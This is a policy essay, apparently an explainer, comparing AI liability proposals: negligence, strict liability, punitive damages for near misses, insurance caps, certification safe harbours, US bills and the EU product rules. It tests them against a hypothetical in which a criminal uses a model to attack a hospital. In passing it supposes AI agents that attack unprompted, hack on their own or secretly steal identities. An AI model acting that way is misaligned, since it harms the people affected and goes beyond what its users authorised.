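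Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence accounts better for a model's benefits to people who never pay for it, such as patients who gain from faster medical research. A court deciding what care was reasonable can consider those benefits, whereas under strict liability a developer might hold back a worthwhile release because it doesn't profit from them. This is a good argument against strict liability for ordinary harms, but less persuasive for catastrophes, where a developer that can't pay in full already avoids part of the cost.

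He wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. First, developers should owe a duty of care for some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. In the hospital case, this might let the chain claim its $1.5 billion. Second, when a model does something like a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. That would help people harmed by a model that attacked unprompted. It is less clear whether it would help the hospital chain, because the model in that case was following a criminal's instructions.

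Choi favours negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI systems. Choi thinks strict liability works best when developers know how to reduce harm but need an incentive to do so. If they don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only punishes them, although Choi accepts that this might suit people who think AI isn't ready for public release.

Because experts disagree about good practice, Choi suggests courts could judge developers by customary care, as they often do with doctors. A developer would avoid liability if it followed an established school of thought, even a minority one. The hospital's lawyers would have to show that the developer's framework fell below the standards of every respected group of developers.

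Like judging doctors by local custom, this standard could protect developers who all overlook the same danger. Several developers, for example, neglected the dangers of their own safety tests. American states raised the standard for doctors, but doing the same for AI developers would be harder if none of them yet has a better practice to copy.

Choi makes the more modest proposal of listing the worst practices, as some cybersecurity bodies have begun to do, which doesn't require agreement on the best one. After 2026, an obvious candidate for the list would be running hacking tests on a model that is accidentally connected to the internet. He also warns that companies might avoid responsibility by giving work to contractors. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence, but they can try to argue that an outside firm made the mistake.

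### Strict liability and damages for near misses

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil says he thinks negligence law is too lenient on developers. He expects courts to check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. The developer in the hospital case could therefore avoid liability by using the standard safeguards, even if it knew that they often failed. Weil adds that customers harmed by a model can at least switch to a competitor. The hospital's patients had no dealings with the developer, so without liability it has little financial reason to protect them.

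He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would extend liability, though not to every harm. A developer would be liable if a victim proved that the AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, the developer could be liable if a user asked an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities. The bill would not help the hospital, because the user intended the attack.

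Some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for. To address this, Weil proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, after near misses. He defines these as smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk it had taken while it was still in business.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and 100 near misses happen for every catastrophe. Damages of $10 billion per near miss would make developers pay for the whole expected loss ($1 trillion divided by 100). If only ten near misses happen for every catastrophe, damages would have to be $100 billion per near miss. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion would face the full cost of the risk only if at least 50 near misses happened for every catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and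 says that government approval of models may be necessary if near misses are rare.

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so making a developer that had followed its safety framework pay them would require a change in the law. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are at least ten times the compensation. A near miss that caused $5 million of harm might support about $45 million in punitive damages, far short of $10 billion. Courts can consider harm that might have happened, but they would need a credible estimate of how likely the catastrophe was.

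Awarding huge damages for small accidents would also give developers a strong reason to conceal those accidents. Hospitals and airlines learned to separate error reporting from punishment, at least in part, for this reason. Weil's proposal covers only incidents that injure someone, and the victims might come forward themselves. But in a case like the hospital attack, they may never find out that an AI model was involved.

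The medical studies don't show whether strict liability would work, because malpractice law is a form of negligence. Changes in damages alone had small effects in those studies, but insurers pay most malpractice awards, and few injured patients receive anything. A large AI developer that had to pay a billion-dollar award itself would probably respond more strongly. Weil acknowledges that even then, liability would do little to encourage safety research that benefits every company, and it couldn't address harms such as election interference, for which no individual could sue.

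### Insurance and a limit on liability

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposes rules for frontier developers modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. This means they would be liable without proof of fault, but only up to a maximum amount, and victims could not sue other companies in the supply chain. The law would also require developers to carry insurance.

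If liability were limited to $1 billion, the developer and its insurer would pay half the loss from the hospital attack. The victims would bear the other half unless the government or their own insurance covered it. In return, they would know whom to sue, would not have to prove carelessness and could count on the money being there. American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement. Each plant buys private insurance, and all the plants share any accident costs above that coverage, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others.

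Weil objects that a limit on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. A developer whose liability is capped at $1 billion would gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the loss from $100 billion to $2 billion. Trout relies on insurers to help make up for this missing incentive by modelling the risks, monitoring their clients and lobbying for stricter regulation.

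Insurance can make a developer more careful if the price reflects the risk. Suppose an insurer covers the full $2 billion loss from an attack like the one on the hospital. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 1%, the expected yearly payout is $20 million. A safeguard that cut the chance to 0.4% would reduce that to $8 million. If the insurer passed on the saving, the developer would gain from any such safeguard costing less than $12 million a year. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, it will charge the same either way, and the developer will have less reason to take care than it would without insurance.

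Trout doubts that insurers reduce risk in every market. Malpractice insurers, for example, seldom base a doctor's premium on the doctor's own record. Close monitoring is more likely where an insurer has only a few clients and one accident could cost it billions, as with nuclear power. Frontier AI also has few companies and potentially enormous losses. But nuclear plant designs change slowly and engineers understand their dangers fairly well, while an AI developer may release a new model before the insurer has finished studying the last one.

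### Legal protection in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and in return certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

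The hospital attack is that kind of misuse, so a certified developer would probably pay nothing. The arrangement would benefit the public only if certification prevented enough attacks to make up for the compensation that victims lose. It has a clear advantage over a safe harbour for developers who follow their own frameworks, because someone other than the developer would set the standard.

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported much less pollution than there was. If AI developers could likewise choose which private body certified them, these bodies might compete by offering the easiest standards, unless the government re-checked a sample of each body's work and withdrew its licence if the work was poor.

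Some evidence from medicine is more favourable to legal protection. Military doctors ordered fewer tests for patients who couldn't sue, with no visible harm to those patients. But unlike AI companies, those doctors were not racing to release a product. In a closer parallel from industrial safety, several organisations accepted a flawed safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. A safe harbour that relied on a similar document could have protected a company whose safety work was poor.

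Ball has also drafted a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that gives the courts a larger role. It combines transparency for frontier AI with a three-year "national learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill would keep and clarify the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence, as a means of holding developers accountable.

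The RISE Act of 2025, a bill before Congress whose text is on congress.wiki, would create a narrower safe harbour. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their AI products make when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation that includes the product's known limitations and failure modes, and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. This makes some sense where a trained professional can read the warnings and check the answer. The protection wouldn't apply to the hospital attack, since the intruder was neither a professional nor serving a client.

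### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making AI creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not be enough, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame.

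A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum would also narrow liability by not holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The victims in the hospital case could then sue only the missing intruder, and the threat of lawsuits would probably do little to keep developers careful about misuse.

Members of Congress have proposed several rules, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

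| Proposal | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI systems as products, with liability for carelessness or defects | Introduced in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar proposal | Duty of care on catastrophic risks, with power to block releases | No published text as of September 2026 |
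| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Announced around the start of October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for harm by AI agents, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin sponsored the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI products sue the companies behind them. Developers could be liable for failing to take reasonable care or for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The hospital's victims might therefore not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove a defect. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the act would set back American AI and the economy.

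The Senate proposal by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar combines a duty of care with direct regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The draft would override state AI laws, so its effect on liability depends partly on whether state negligence claims survive. Nobody can tell whether they would without the bill's text.

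Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Roll Call instead described the standard as reckless design. The difference would matter in the hospital case, because a jury might find a developer that followed its framework careless but would be much less likely to find it reckless.

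Accounts also differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. At the hearing that Hawley chaired, other Republicans warned against falling behind China. Ohm urged Congress to go beyond liability for carelessness and make developers strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. Under that rule, the hospital's patients could recover damages without proving fault, but the chain might not recover its lost income.

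Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is closer to Weil's position. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), and Stanciuc adds that reasonable care would be no defence. It may not apply to the hospital attack, because it covers harm by AI agents and a court would have to decide whether the agent or the intruder caused the shutdown.

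Trahan had earlier worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Liability could fill some of the gap left by overriding state laws, provided the federal law didn't also block injury claims.

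The Future of Life Institute wrote its two bills for state legislatures to adopt. Its strict liability bill would hold developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model that anyone can download. It would also void contracts that pass the cost to smaller companies. But its fixed thresholds could produce odd results. An attack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would trigger strict liability, but if it destroyed $900 million, the victims might have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute's product liability bill has no such threshold, so the two bills would work better together than either alone.

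### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

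The directive makes this proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. In most cases, a developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Following a required safety process doesn't guarantee that a company will win.

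In the hospital case, the patients could claim for their injuries if they showed that weak safeguards made the model defective. The intruder's role would not reduce what the developer owed them. But the directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital chain could not use it to recover any of its $1.5 billion. It would have to rely on national laws, which mostly require proof of fault and differ from country to country.

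The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

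In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, law professor Andrea Bertolini argued that the withdrawn proposal would have achieved little because victims would still have had to prove fault. He instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The hospital chain would then not have to work out which company in the supply chain had made the mistake. But the EU's list of high-risk systems is based mainly on what a system is for, so it might not include a general-purpose model that an intruder uses to commit a crime.
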